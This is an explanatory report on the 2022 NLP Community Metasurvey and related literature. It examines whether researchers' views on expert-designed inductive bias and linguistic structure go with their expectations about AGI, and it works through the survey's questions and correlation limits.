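# Survey evidence on researchers' views of inductive bias and their expectations about AGI

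## Why views on built-in structure might go with views on AGI

Artificial intelligence researchers have long disagreed about how much structure to build into a system before it learns. Some think a system for language or reasoning needs structure designed by experts, such as a grammar or a set of logical rules. Others expect a general learning method to pick up whatever it needs, given enough data and computing power. People often assume that the first group expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive later than the second does. AGI means, roughly, a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary widely.

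The best-known survey with questions about both linguistic structure and AGI is the NLP Community Metasurvey, reported in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022). Its respondents were researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. It had no question about when AGI would arrive, so anyone using it to test whether researchers who want built-in structure expect AGI later has to infer those dates from other answers.

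### Inductive bias

Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. A learner that goes beyond its examples must therefore favour some rules over others, and whatever makes it do so is its inductive bias. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, built an experiment around a case from English. A learner that sees "The zebra does chuckle" become "Does the zebra chuckle?" could conclude that a question moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, or that it moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules fit this example, but they give different results for a sentence like "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". Moving the first auxiliary produces "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary produces the correct question, "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?"

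The three researchers trained small neural networks on sentences that left the choice open, then tested them on sentences that settled it. In a second task with the same setup, a verb could agree with either its grammatical subject or the nearest noun. Some networks that processed sentences word by word followed the structural rule for questions, but in the second task they overwhelmingly made the verb agree with the nearest noun. Only one type of network followed the structural rule in both tasks. Its connections matched the correct grammatical tree of each sentence, which the researchers supplied. It produced the right first word for 99% of the test questions and the right main verb for 94% of the agreement sentences.

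That network is a clear case of expert-designed structure, since people who knew English grammar decided where the branches went. The same experiment also showed that networks can have biases that nobody designed. Swapping one standard memory component for another changed which rule a network tended to learn for forming questions, although neither component had any obvious connection with grammar. When the training sentences distinguished between the rules, both word-by-word and tree-shaped networks learned the one the sentences supported. So every learner has an inductive bias, and enough of the right data can override it. Researchers disagree about whether people need to build in strong biases deliberately.

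### Nativism, empiricism and the bitter lesson

Philosophers and psychologists have had a version of this argument about the human mind for centuries. Cain, in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, describes a nativist about some body of knowledge as someone who thinks it belongs to the mind's initial state, or develops from that state without input from the environment. An empiricist thinks people acquire it through experience, above all by learning. The most extreme empiricists hold that people acquire all their knowledge through a few general-purpose learning mechanisms, while the most extreme nativists hold that the mind is a collection of specialised modules, each with its own concepts and knowledge. Other views fall between these. The psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke, for example, hold that infants start with a handful of core systems, for such things as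 objects and number, and learn a great deal on top of them.

Nativists about language argue from the poverty of the stimulus. They claim that children hear too few of the sentences that would rule out the wrong grammatical rules, yet still learn the right ones, so they must have some innate bias towards those rules.

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus extended the question to machines. He described cognition as a function of built-in algorithms, built-in formats for representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have no built-in formats or knowledge, and only the bare minimum of built-in algorithms. In a debate in October 2017, he had proposed ten elements that AI might need from the start, including representations of objects, operations over variables, and causality. His opponent Yann LeCun,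 a pioneer of deep learning, replied that none of the ten had to be innate. Marcus wrote in 2018, four years before the Metasurvey, that the views of AI researchers in general were "largely unknown", partly because few of them ever discussed the matter in those terms.

An engineer could accept that children are born with a bias towards grammar and still expect a machine to manage without one by training on far more text. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) puts the language a person learns from at some 10 million to 100 million words, while large language models train on trillions.

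The best-known case against built-in structure is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and reward. Sutton argued from the history of AI that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, by a wide margin. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of positions beat programs that encoded human understanding of the game, and the same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed features. Each time, he argued, human knowledge helped at first, then progress levelled off, and the breakthrough came from search or learning on a larger scale. He concluded that researchers should build in only "meta-methods"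 for finding structure and let the machine discover the structure itself.

Marcus had already interpreted the Go result as evidence for built-in structure. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned without examples of human play, but its programmers gave it the rules, the layout of the board, a way of exploiting the board's symmetries and a procedure for searching through possible moves. The disagreement is partly about labels. Sutton counts tree search as a general method and Marcus counts it as innate machinery, so they could agree on every fact about the program and still disagree about whether it supports building in structure.

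### From missing structure to a later AGI

The assumption about timelines, meaning when people expect AGI to arrive, rests on the view that current systems lack some structure that general intelligence requires. On this view, scaling (giving established methods more computation and data) will not supply that structure, so people have to work out what it is and how to build it. That takes time, so someone who holds this view would expect AGI later than someone who thinks scaling is enough.

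Marcus has defended the first steps of this argument for years. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports that in December 2025 he called large language models "a dress rehearsal" for AGI and complained that they lack models of the world. According to the host's summary in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he argued at a software conference in 2026 that language models will not reach AGI unless developers combine them with symbolic techniques, which work with explicit rules and variables.

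Someone who accepts all of that need not expect AGI to take long, because the missing piece might be found soon. In the same conversation, Marcus said that AI companies had quietly begun to adopt symbolic methods, and gave Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code as an example. If he is right, some of the structure is already being built in, and the need for it is no reason to expect much delay.

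People may not have to build in structure by hand. Griffiths and colleagues argue that training can give a network biases that researchers used to think required explicit symbols. Much of their evidence comes from meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small learning problems until it can learn new ones of the same kind quickly. *Not-So-Strange Love* (2026), a commentary on language models and linguistics, describes using this technique to distil a formal theory of language into a network, which then learned new languages quickly and extrapolated well. This approach doesn't fit neatly into either camp, because experts chose the structure but the network acquired it through training. The biases of large networks may also differ in kind from a hand-written grammar. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) describes them as more like soft preferences among hypotheses than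 hard limits on what a network can learn.

Experiments on learning structure from modest amounts of data have had mixed results. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 10 million to 100 million words, about as many as a child might encounter. They tested the networks on four constructions that nativists consider hard to learn from evidence alone, including the kind of question in the zebra example. With no built-in syntax, the networks did better than chance after only 10 million words, but they improved more slowly than children do as the input grew. Adding three human-inspired biases improved the networks' grammar overall, but did not consistently improve their performance on the four test constructions. These results count against the claim that the right rules can be learned only with innate syntax. They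 leave open whether some other bias would close the gap with children, though a developer with trillions of words of training data may not need to close it.

The reasoning can also fail because structure may be necessary for some tasks but irrelevant to AGI. The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich told Marcus that, in his view, most people in the field thought methods for adding symbolic rules were "very useful from an engineering point of view" but no part of a plausible theory of general intelligence. Someone who thinks that way can agree with the Metasurvey's statement that expert-designed biases will be necessary for some important problems in NLP without drawing any conclusion about AGI.

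A researcher can also reject built-in knowledge and still doubt that present systems are close to AGI. Sutton seems to be an example. In *the last few months have been devastating*, Marcus (2025) reports that Sutton thanked him in September 2025 for his criticisms of language models and agreed with them. The bitter lesson favours methods that scale with computation, but someone who accepts it may think the right one has yet to appear.

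Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues link disagreements of this kind to AGI timelines in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review that RAND published in April 2026. They call the question of whether scaling existing deep-learning methods will be enough for AGI "arguably the central disagreement" in forecasting it. They associate the view that scaling is enough with AGI in the late 2020s to early 2030s, the view that deep learning needs targeted innovations with the mid-2030s to the 2040s, and the view that it faces fundamental limits with the 2050s or later.

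The review presents evidence on whether scaling will work. Performance has improved predictably with computation over several orders of magnitude, which favours the first group, while failures on unfamiliar problems and a finite stock of good human-written text favour the others. This evidence does not show that researchers who doubt scaling give later dates for AGI. For that link, Sarma and colleagues rely on published arguments and a few prominent individuals, and their descriptions of the camps already include the dates. Their report is a synthesis of existing literature, not a systematic review, and language models drafted most of the text under human direction and checking.

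LeCun, one of their own examples, fits the scheme badly. They put him among those who want new methods, yet they quote him in 2024 as saying that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade" and warning that it could take much longer. The early end of that range overlaps with the dates they attribute to the scaling camp. LeCun also told Marcus that none of the ten elements had to be innate. He wants a new architecture but not expert-designed structure, so the two positions are separate.

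### What a survey can measure

A survey can show how views go together across a whole field, which arguments and the opinions of famous researchers cannot. The usual summary is a correlation. For answers on a scale from agreement to disagreement, the Spearman correlation is suitable. It compares the order in which two questions rank the respondents, and is +1 if the two orders match exactly, -1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if answers show no consistent tendency to rise or fall together.

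Suppose that 100 researchers are asked whether built-in structure is necessary and whether AI is getting closer to AGI. Fifty say structure is necessary, and 20 of them also say AI is getting closer to AGI. Of the other 50, 30 say it is. The correlation between the two answers is -0.2. As expected, researchers who think structure is necessary are less likely to say AI is getting closer to AGI, but anyone who guessed each researcher's view of AGI from their view of structure would be wrong 40 times out of 100. The correlation also doesn't explain why the two views are related. One belief might lead to the other, or both might come from something else, such as a researcher's training.

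It also matters whether a survey asks about progress towards AGI, the size of its effects, or when it will arrive. The Metasurvey included a statement that recent large-scale modelling is a significant step towards AGI. A respondent could agree and still think that a hundred more such steps remain. Another statement held that automation through AI could plausibly change society this century on at least the scale of the Industrial Revolution. This concerns the size of effects but doesn't mention AGI, so a respondent could agree while expecting narrower systems to cause the change. A survey that asks when AGI will arrive can collect years or probabilities.

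Only the last of these gives a timeline, and that timeline depends on which event the respondent has in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that develops it, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects society. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

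## What the 2022 NLP survey asked, and whom

Eleven researchers, most of them at the University of Washington or New York University, ran the Metasurvey in May and June 2022. They reported the results that August, and a peer-reviewed version appeared in July 2023 at the annual conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for NLP. The survey closed about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the large language models respondents knew were ones like GPT-3 and Google's PaLM.

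Michael and colleagues modeled their survey on the PhilPapers Surveys, in which David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers for their own views and for their guesses about what other philosophers thought. Bourget and Chalmers suspected that the "received wisdom" in a field might reflect what people believe their colleagues think, which can be wrong. Respondents to the NLP survey said whether they agreed with each of 32 statements. At the end of each group of statements, they estimated what share of the field would agree, choosing one of five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%.

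The team picked statements that NLP researchers publicly disagreed about. They drew up a long list, voted to cut it to about 30, and tested the wording on about 26 people in February and March 2022.

### Who answered, and on what scale

The survey was open to anyone doing NLP research, but it targeted active researchers, defined as people with at least two papers at ACL venues in the previous three years. Of the 480 people who completed it, 327 met that condition, and the published results cover only those 327. The organizers counted 6,323 people who qualified, so about 5% of the target group responded. The respondents were volunteers, not a random sample, and most lived in the United States.

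Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree with each statement. There was no midpoint, so that people would consider which side they were on. Respondents were told to choose a weak answer even if they leaned only slightly one way, such as "depends, leaning negative". Those who could not choose a side could answer that the question was ill-posed, that they were insufficiently informed, or that they preferred not to say. For every statement, fewer than 20% chose one of these three answers.

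The published agreement rates combine "agree" with "weakly agree" and leave out everyone who took no side. A rate of 50% therefore means that half of those who took a side agreed or weakly agreed with the statement.

### The statements on structure and on AGI

Eight of the 32 statements matter most here. Four come from a group about scale, inductive bias and neighbouring fields, and four from a group about AGI and major risks. The table summarises each statement and gives the share of respondents who agreed with it and the average share that respondents predicted would agree.

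| Statement | In substance | Agreed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2-1 | With the computing power and data that could exist this century, scaled-up versions of established techniques will be enough to solve any important practical problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| Q2-2 | Discrete, general-purpose representations based on linguistic theory, such as syntax or semantic graphs, will be necessary to solve some important practical problems in NLP | 50% | 38% |
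| Q2-3 | Strong inductive biases designed by experts, such as a universal grammar or symbolic systems, will be necessary to solve some important practical problems in NLP | 51% | 37% |
| Q2-4 | At least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 will probably owe clear inspiration to specific, non-trivial findings from the past 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science | 61% | 42% |
| Q3-1 | NLP researchers should make it a significant priority to understand how AGI might develop and what benefits and risks it would bring | 58% | 56% |
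| Q3-2 | Recent large-scale modelling, for example of language, is a significant step towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Q3-3 | Automation through AI could plausibly change the economy and society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| Q3-4 | Decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |

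Q2-2 is about linguistic structure, Q2-3 about inductive bias and Q3-2 about progress towards AGI. The main text of the 2023 version gives the predicted agreement with Q2-3 as 31%, but its chart shows 37%. The chart is probably right, since according to the 2022 version, respondents underestimated agreement with Q2-2, Q2-3 and Q2-4 by 12 to 19 points.

The scaling statement, Q2-1, had the largest gap between predicted and actual agreement in the survey. Respondents thought that nearly half of their colleagues agreed with it, but only about one in six did. They underestimated support for linguistic structure and expert-designed biases. Their average guess about how many colleagues saw recent work as a step towards AGI was almost exactly right.

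### No question about when AGI would arrive

Samuel Bowman, one of the survey's authors, wrote in *Survey of NLP Researchers*, an online post about the results, that the survey "didn't target AGI timelines". Two of its statements mention AGI, and neither gives a date. Several other statements do give dates or periods. Respondents judged whether industry would produce the most-cited papers of the next ten years, what would inspire the leading systems of 2030, and whether an "NLP winter", a fall of at least half in funding and jobs, would come within 10 years (30% agreed) or within 30 (62%).

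The answers about an NLP winter also cannot show how fast people expected AI to advance. Michael and colleagues point out that respondents might expect a winter because innovation will stall, because NLP will merge with the rest of AI, or because a few rich companies will monopolise progress. The last two reasons need not reflect pessimism about the technology.

Q3-3 mentions sweeping change "in this century", but this is too broad to show when respondents expected AGI. The century had more than 78 years left in mid-2022, so someone who expected AGI in 2030 and someone who expected it in 2095 could both agree. Bowman's post lists this result under the heading "AGI could be revolutionary", but the change need not come from AGI. Many respondents seem to have distinguished the two ideas, since 23% agreed that revolutionary change was plausible but disagreed that understanding AGI should be a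 significant priority.

The word "plausibly" makes the statement weaker still. A commenter on Bowman's post said that some people might take "plausible" to mean a chance of 1% or more, and others that something is not completely impossible. Bowman accepted the criticism and said that much of the variation in wording came from the pilot studies, where participants had pushed for versions that people would see as controversial.

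The AGI-progress question is closer to the subject, but it concerns the direction of recent work, not how long AGI will take. A researcher who thinks large models will lead to AGI, but only after another 70 years, would agree with the statement. A colleague who thinks large models are a dead end, but expects a different approach to produce AGI within 15 years, would disagree. Inferring timelines from their answers would wrongly suggest that the first researcher expects AGI sooner.

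Respondents may also have understood "AGI" differently. The survey left the term undefined because some people would have objected to any definition, and it told respondents to answer according to how they thought the community should use the term. Two people with identical expectations about what AI will be able to do, and when, could therefore disagree about how big a step GPT-3 was. Someone who sets the bar for AGI at human performance on most office work could see it as a big step, while someone who also requires physical skill and scientific originality might see it as a small one.

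### What "necessary" and "some" commit a respondent to

In the linguistic-structure and inductive-bias questions, respondents rated their agreement with a statement that something "will be necessary" for "some important real-world problems or applications in NLP". A single such problem is enough to make the statement true. A researcher who thinks that translation between English and French needs no built-in grammar, but that work on a language with only a few hours of recordings does, should therefore agree. Disagreeing means believing that no important NLP problem will ever need such help. That is the bolder position, and about half of the respondents disagreed at least weakly.

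None of this implies that AGI needs expert-designed structure. That conclusion also requires the premise that AGI must be able to solve the problem in question. Under a demanding definition, AGI must be able to do any task that a competent human linguist can do. Under a looser one, a system could qualify while failing at a few specialised tasks. The problem might also be a practical one, such as running a translator on a cheap phone, where built-in structure makes up for a shortage of memory or computing power. A system in a large data centre would not have that shortage.

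The scaling statement is worded the opposite way. It says that established techniques will be enough for "any" important problem, so one exception makes it false, which helps to explain why so few people agreed with it. Respondents could also reject it without favoring expert-designed structure, because they could think a new and more general learning method is needed. The percentages suggest that many took this position. If 83% rejected the scaling statement and 49% rejected the inductive-bias statement, then at least about 32% rejected both, though the exact minimum depends on how many people took no side.

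### Four ways to combine the answers

Respondents could agree or disagree with the statement about inductive bias and, separately, with the one about AGI progress. All four combinations of answers make sense, and researchers or companies have argued for each of them or for something close to it.

Someone who agrees with both may think that large models have supplied part of what AGI needs and symbolic methods will have to supply the rest. *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (Scientific American, 2025, first published by Nature) reports that IBM backs neurosymbolic techniques, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, as a path to AGI. Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tells the magazine that he wants a flexible "conductor" that can coordinate the two kinds of system in any domain, and says "that would be AGI for me".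 How soon he should expect AGI depends on how hard the conductor is to build.

The usual assumption is about sceptics who agree that expert-designed biases are necessary but deny that recent models are a significant step toward AGI. They think large models imitate patterns in text and do not address the central problems of reasoning. Most of them probably expect AGI to take a long time. But a researcher who builds grammars for languages with little written text, regards AGI as a muddled idea, and has no timeline for it could give the same two answers.

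A believer in scaling would give the opposite pair of answers, rejecting expert-designed biases and seeing recent models as a significant step. That person may expect AGI soon, or may think the remaining steps will need computing power that nobody can afford for decades.

Respondents in the last group reject both statements. They think that machines should learn their own structure but that the large models of 2022 were not learning in the right way. Sutton, who shares some of Marcus's doubts about language models, comes close to this view. He told Nature in 2025 that adding a symbolic, "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". According to the same article, LeCun, who also wants a new architecture, has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Because respondents in this group doubt progress towards AGI without wanting built-in structure,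 they would weaken any link between the two views.

### How the forecasts stand in late 2026

Michael and colleagues describe the statements about scale, structure and bias as "(somewhat) falsifiable predictions". The qualification is fair. A system that solves a problem without built-in structure shows that the problem doesn't require it, but success with built-in structure shows only that the structure was useful, since the problem might also be solvable without it.

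In robotics, the AI researcher Jiayuan Mao built a system in which a neural network recognises objects and a symbolic algorithm answers questions about how they are arranged. According to Scientific American, she said that a purely neural system would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, and hers needed a tenth as many. With one hundredth of the examples, it still reached 92%. That is a large advantage when data is scarce, but by her figures a purely neural system would also reach 99% with enough examples.

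#### Linguistic structure

The claim about linguistic structure looks weaker than it did in 2022, at least for the main applications in widely written languages. Opitz, Wein and Schneider (2025), in *Natural Language Processing RELIES on Linguistics*, write that developers have refined large language models with feedback on their conversation but, "so far as we know", have given them no direct biases about grammar or about how meanings combine. The three looked for such biases in the published training procedure of Meta's Llama 3.1 and found none. Companies don't disclose everything about their best models, so some might use linguistic structure without saying so. But if a hand-built grammar gave a large advantage, developers who publish their methods would probably mention it.

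One way to challenge the nativist argument is to find a general-purpose learner that comes to prefer the patterns of human language with no innate bias specific to language. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026) offers language models as such a learner in the case of word order. This bears more directly on whether linguistic structure has to be built in than on whether models use it. A network might learn to represent syntax internally during training, and syntax would then matter to how it works even though no expert put it there. The wording of Q2-2, that discrete representations "will be necessary", doesn't specify whether people will have to supply them.

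Those who agreed with the statement can still point to languages with little data. Opitz and colleagues give the example of polysynthetic languages in Canada, in which one word can express what takes a sentence in English. A speech recogniser that uses the word as its basic unit keeps encountering words that weren't in its training data, and linguists can explain why and suggest smaller units. The same article describes a 2024 study in which language models translated a language using a single grammar book. Even the largest models did considerably worse than a linguist who knew the language only from the same book. Models have improved a great deal since then, but if one now succeeded, it would be relying on a linguist's description of the language, supplied as text instead of as part of the program, and respondents in 2022 could reasonably have disagreed about whether that counts.

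Opitz and colleagues say the future of explicit linguistic representations "remains to be seen" for translation and question answering in languages with plenty of data, and they report mixed results from neurosymbolic models. Much of their case for linguistics concerns other work, such as choosing data, testing systems and explaining what models do. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* likewise argues that linguistic theory is indispensable for understanding language models. A researcher can accept both arguments and still answer "disagree" to Q2-2, because a theory may be needed to study a system without having to be built into it.

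#### Symbolic tools and expert-designed biases

Q2-3 is harder to judge, because the most capable AI systems now routinely work with symbolic tools. A language model may write a program, run it and use the output. Marcus counts this as the combination he has long recommended. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), he argued that a model that runs code relies on symbolic AI for a significant share of the job. Citing leaked source code, he added that Claude Code has at its centre a 3,167-line component full of if-then rules, with 486 branch points. His opponents could reply that the language model does the difficult part and that ordinary software has always contained if-then rules.

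The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, raises the same question on a larger scale. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he released it in November 2026 only as code for Lean, a program that checks proofs by fixed logical rules. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the code is about 17 million lines long and that written versions came to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean community certified the day after its release that the code proves the statement.

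On a strict reading, this proof does not support the statement in Q2-3, even though Lean is a symbolic system designed by experts and the statement includes "symbolic systems" as an example. An inductive bias is in place before a learner sees the data, while a proof checker accepts or rejects what a trained model produces. If developers also train a model on the checker's verdicts, the checker shapes what the model learns as a source of feedback, which one can call either built-in structure or more training data. Under either label, the case may not bear on the statement, because proving theorems is not obviously a problem in NLP.

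The word "necessary" is hard to apply here too. Claude might have found much of the argument without Lean. But nobody could have checked 250,000 pages by hand in a day, and if solving a problem includes knowing that the answer is right, the checker looks close to indispensable. Scientific American calls the definition of neurosymbolic AI "blurry", and Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call the field a "broad church". They consider it the most promising path to systems that combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning, which is a weaker claim than calling it the only path. Anyone answering Q2-3 today has to decide whether a tool that a model calls is part of the system's design, which few respondents would have had to do in mid-2022.

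#### The most-cited systems of 2030

Q2-4 is the only one of the three forecasts with a deadline. The survey team doubted it from the start. They wrote that even the most-cited systems of 2022 seemed to owe little more to cognitive science than rough versions of neurons, attention and tokens, ideas that are all much more than 50 years old. Bowman called the 61% who agreed with the forecast "very optimistic".

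The spread of symbolic tools does little to support the forecast. Marcus says that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Herbert Simon, founders of AI in the 1950s, would have recognised the methods in Claude Code at once, so most of those methods are too old to qualify. Meta-learning research, which draws on recent studies of how people learn, is a better candidate. Griffiths and colleagues describe small networks that acquired more humanlike ways of combining rules through meta-learning. For the forecast to come true, one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 would have to draw clearly and specifically on such work, and people would have to agree on what counts as "clear inspiration".

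## How strongly the answers went together

Michael and colleagues calculated a correlation for every pair of statements in the Metasurvey but printed only the largest. They did not print the correlations of AGI progress with linguistic structure or with inductive bias, the two that matter most here, so neither can have been large. Some arithmetic shows how large they could have been and what the possible values would mean.

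### From answers to a correlation

The calculation first orders the answers as disagree, weakly disagree, "other" (any answer that takes no side), weakly agree, and agree. "Other" fits poorly in the middle, because someone who calls a question ill-posed is not halfway between agreeing and disagreeing. When Michael and colleagues left those answers out, the results were nearly identical.

Each answer then becomes a rank. *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes* (de Winter, Gosling and Potter, 2016) describes the standard method, in which people who give the same answer share the average of the ranks they occupy. The Spearman correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of those ranks. An example with five invented respondents shows how it works.

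| Respondent | Linguistic structure is necessary | Rank | Recent work is a step towards AGI | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agree | 4.5 | Disagree | 1 |
| B | Agree | 4.5 | Weakly agree | 3.5 |
| C | Weakly agree | 3 | Weakly disagree | 2 |
| D | Other | 2 | Agree | 5 |
| E | Disagree | 1 | Weakly agree | 3.5 |

The average rank is 3. Respondent A is 1.5 above it on structure and 2 below it on AGI, and these distances multiply to -3. The products for all five people add up to -5.25. The squared distances add up to 9.5 for each question. Dividing -5.25 by the square root of 9.5 × 9.5, which is 9.5, gives a correlation of -0.55. This division keeps the correlation between -1 and +1.

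With 327 respondents and five possible answers, an average of 65 people share each rank. The distance in rank between neighbouring answers depends on how many people chose them. Few people chose "other", so it adds little distance between "weakly disagree" and "weakly agree". This helps explain why leaving it out changed so little.

### The published correlations

The survey's 32 statements form 496 pairs, 79 within the same section of the questionnaire and 417 between sections. Correlations tended to be stronger within a section, but the published tables list only the largest correlations between sections, 20 in the 2022 version and ten in the 2023 version. They therefore don't show how closely views on linguistic structure and on inductive bias went together, since those two statements are in the same section.

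Eight of the 20 listed pairs include a statement about structure, scaling or AGI.

| Statement | Paired with | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent work is a step towards AGI (Q3-2) | A model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense (Q4-1) | +0.42 | 18% |
| Linguistic structure is necessary (Q2-2) | A model trained only on text could understand language (Q4-1) | -0.38 | 14% |
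| Linguistic structure is necessary (Q2-2) | NLP should make more use of insights from other disciplines (Q5-7) | +0.35 | 12% |
| Linguistic structure is necessary (Q2-2) | The field focuses too much on scale (Q5-1) | +0.34 | 12% |
| Linguistic structure is necessary (Q2-2) | A model that also learns from images or other data could understand language (Q4-2) | -0.30 | 9% |
| Scaling is enough (Q2-1) | A model trained only on text could understand language (Q4-1) | +0.30 | 9% |
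| Scaling is enough (Q2-1) | A model that also learns from images or other data could understand language (Q4-2) | +0.29 | 8% |
| Recent work is a step towards AGI (Q3-2) | Text-only tests can measure language understanding (Q4-3) | +0.28 | 8% |

Shared variance, the square of the correlation, is the fraction of the variation in one set of ranks that a straight-line prediction from the other set would account for.

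About half of the respondents agreed with the language-understanding statement, Q4-1. They were more likely than the others to see recent work as a step towards AGI and less likely to think linguistic structure necessary. Answers to Q4-1 account for less than a fifth of the variation in the AGI answers, and their correlation with the answers on linguistic structure is weaker.

Michael and colleagues called all their correlations "weak to moderate". By the standards of social psychology, the largest are fairly strong. De Winter and colleagues cite a review of 322 meta-analyses in which correlations averaged 0.21, ignoring sign, and 95% were no larger than 0.5.

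The inductive-bias statement, Q2-3, is not on the list, although it resembles the linguistic-structure statement and almost the same share of respondents agreed with it. If respondents had answered the two identically, Q2-3 would also have had a correlation of -0.38 with language understanding and would be on the list. Some people must have accepted only one of the statements, or held one view more firmly than the other. A correlation for linguistic structure is therefore an unreliable substitute for one about expert-designed biases in general.

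### A limit of 0.28

The 2022 list ranks pairs of statements by the absolute value of their correlation, and the smallest value on it is 0.28. No pair on the list combines a statement from the scale and structure group with one from the AGI group, so each of the 16 such pairs must have a correlation between about -0.28 and +0.28. These include the statements on linguistic structure and inductive bias, each paired with the statement on AGI progress and with Q3-3, which is about change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The shorter list in the 2023 version stops at 0.34, so on its own it would give a looser limit.

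Michael and colleagues report that correlations larger than 0.11 were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Smaller correlations would be hard to distinguish from no association. If the survey detected a link between answers about structure and AGI progress, the correlation was between 0.11 and 0.28.

Neither the text nor the tables give the correlation's sign. Both versions include a chart of all the correlations, but it shows each one as a coloured square on a scale from -1 to +1, with no number. Values of -0.1 and +0.1 are only a tenth of that scale apart, and readers can't get an exact value from a shade. The survey also has a website where people can explore the results, including differences between demographic groups. But Michael and colleagues promised respondents not to publish individual answers, so outsiders cannot redo the calculation from the raw data.

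The correlations with language understanding don't determine the sign of the correlation between thinking structure necessary and seeing progress towards AGI. People who think structure necessary tend to doubt that models could understand language, and people who doubt that tend not to see progress towards AGI. But the doubters who think structure necessary and the doubters who don't see progress towards AGI may be largely different people.

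Spearman correlations are Pearson correlations of ranks, so if two of the correlations among three questions are known, a formula gives the exact range for the third. If the known correlations are *r* and *s*, the third must lie within √((1 - *r*²)(1 - *s*²)) of their product. For -0.38 and +0.42, the product is -0.16 and the square root is 0.84, so the third correlation could be anything from almost -1 to +0.68. Its sign would be certain only if the squares of the known correlations added up to more than 1, and they add up to 0.32.

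A negative correlation is still the better guess. For the overall correlation to be zero, views on structure and AGI would have to be positively correlated among people who gave the same answer about language understanding, with a partial correlation of about +0.19. Some respondents would fit that pattern, such as someone who doubts that text-only models understand anything but thinks they will lead to AGI once combined with symbolic methods. It would be surprising if enough people held such views to cancel out the negative link.

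### What the possible values would mean

Percentages make these numbers easier to judge. If one treats every answer as a yes or a no, the correlation becomes the phi coefficient. Revelle and Gurtler, in *phi*, a page of statistical software documentation, give a formula for it that amounts to this:

phi = (*a* - *R* × *C*) / √(*R* × (1 - *R*) × *C* × (1 - *C*))

Here *R* is the share who agree with the first statement, *C* the share who agree with the second, and *a* the share who agree with both. With *R* at 0.50 for linguistic structure and *C* at 0.57 for AGI progress, *R* × *C* is 0.285 and the denominator is 0.2475. For phi to be -0.28, *a* must be about 0.216. So 43% of those who think linguistic structure is necessary (0.216 out of 0.50) see progress towards AGI, compared with 71% of the rest. The table shows the same calculation for other values.

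| Correlation | See progress towards AGI, among those who think structure necessary | See progress towards AGI, among the rest | Correct guesses about AGI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.28 | 43% | 71% | 64% |
| -0.16 | 49% | 65% | 58% |
| -0.11 | 52% | 62% | 57% |
| 0 | 57% | 57% | 57% |

These percentages are an illustration, not survey results, and the survey's own coefficient is based on five levels of agreement. One pair for which both percentages and a correlation were published suggests that the conversion is roughly right. About 22% of respondents worked in industry, and 68% of those respondents wanted NLP to use more insights from other disciplines, compared with 82% of all respondents. Treating the answers as yes or no gives a correlation of -0.19, close to the published Spearman correlation of -0.21.

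The last column of the table shows how often a researcher's view of structure would correctly predict their view of AGI progress. Guessing "yes" for everyone would be right 57% of the time. At a correlation of -0.11, knowing researchers' views on structure would not improve on that, because a majority of both groups would see progress. At -0.16, it would raise the figure to 58%. At -0.28, more than a third of guesses would still be wrong, although the difference between the groups would be noticeable, with 43% of one and 71% of the other seeing progress.

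For comparison, Michael and colleagues describe the answers to the two AGI statements as "highly correlated". Among respondents who thought that understanding AGI should be a priority for NLP researchers, 74% also saw recent work as a step towards AGI, compared with 37% of those who disagreed. That is a gap of 37 percentage points and a phi of about 0.37. The corresponding gap between people who think linguistic structure is necessary and everyone else is at most about three-quarters as large.

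When both statements divide people roughly in half, the gap in percentage points is about 100 times the correlation (phi). This doesn't hold when far more people agree with one of the statements than disagree. Of the 87% who expected NLP to have a good effect on the world in future, 32% thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe, compared with 60% of the others. The gap is 28 points, but phi is only about -0.20 because so few people were in the smaller group.

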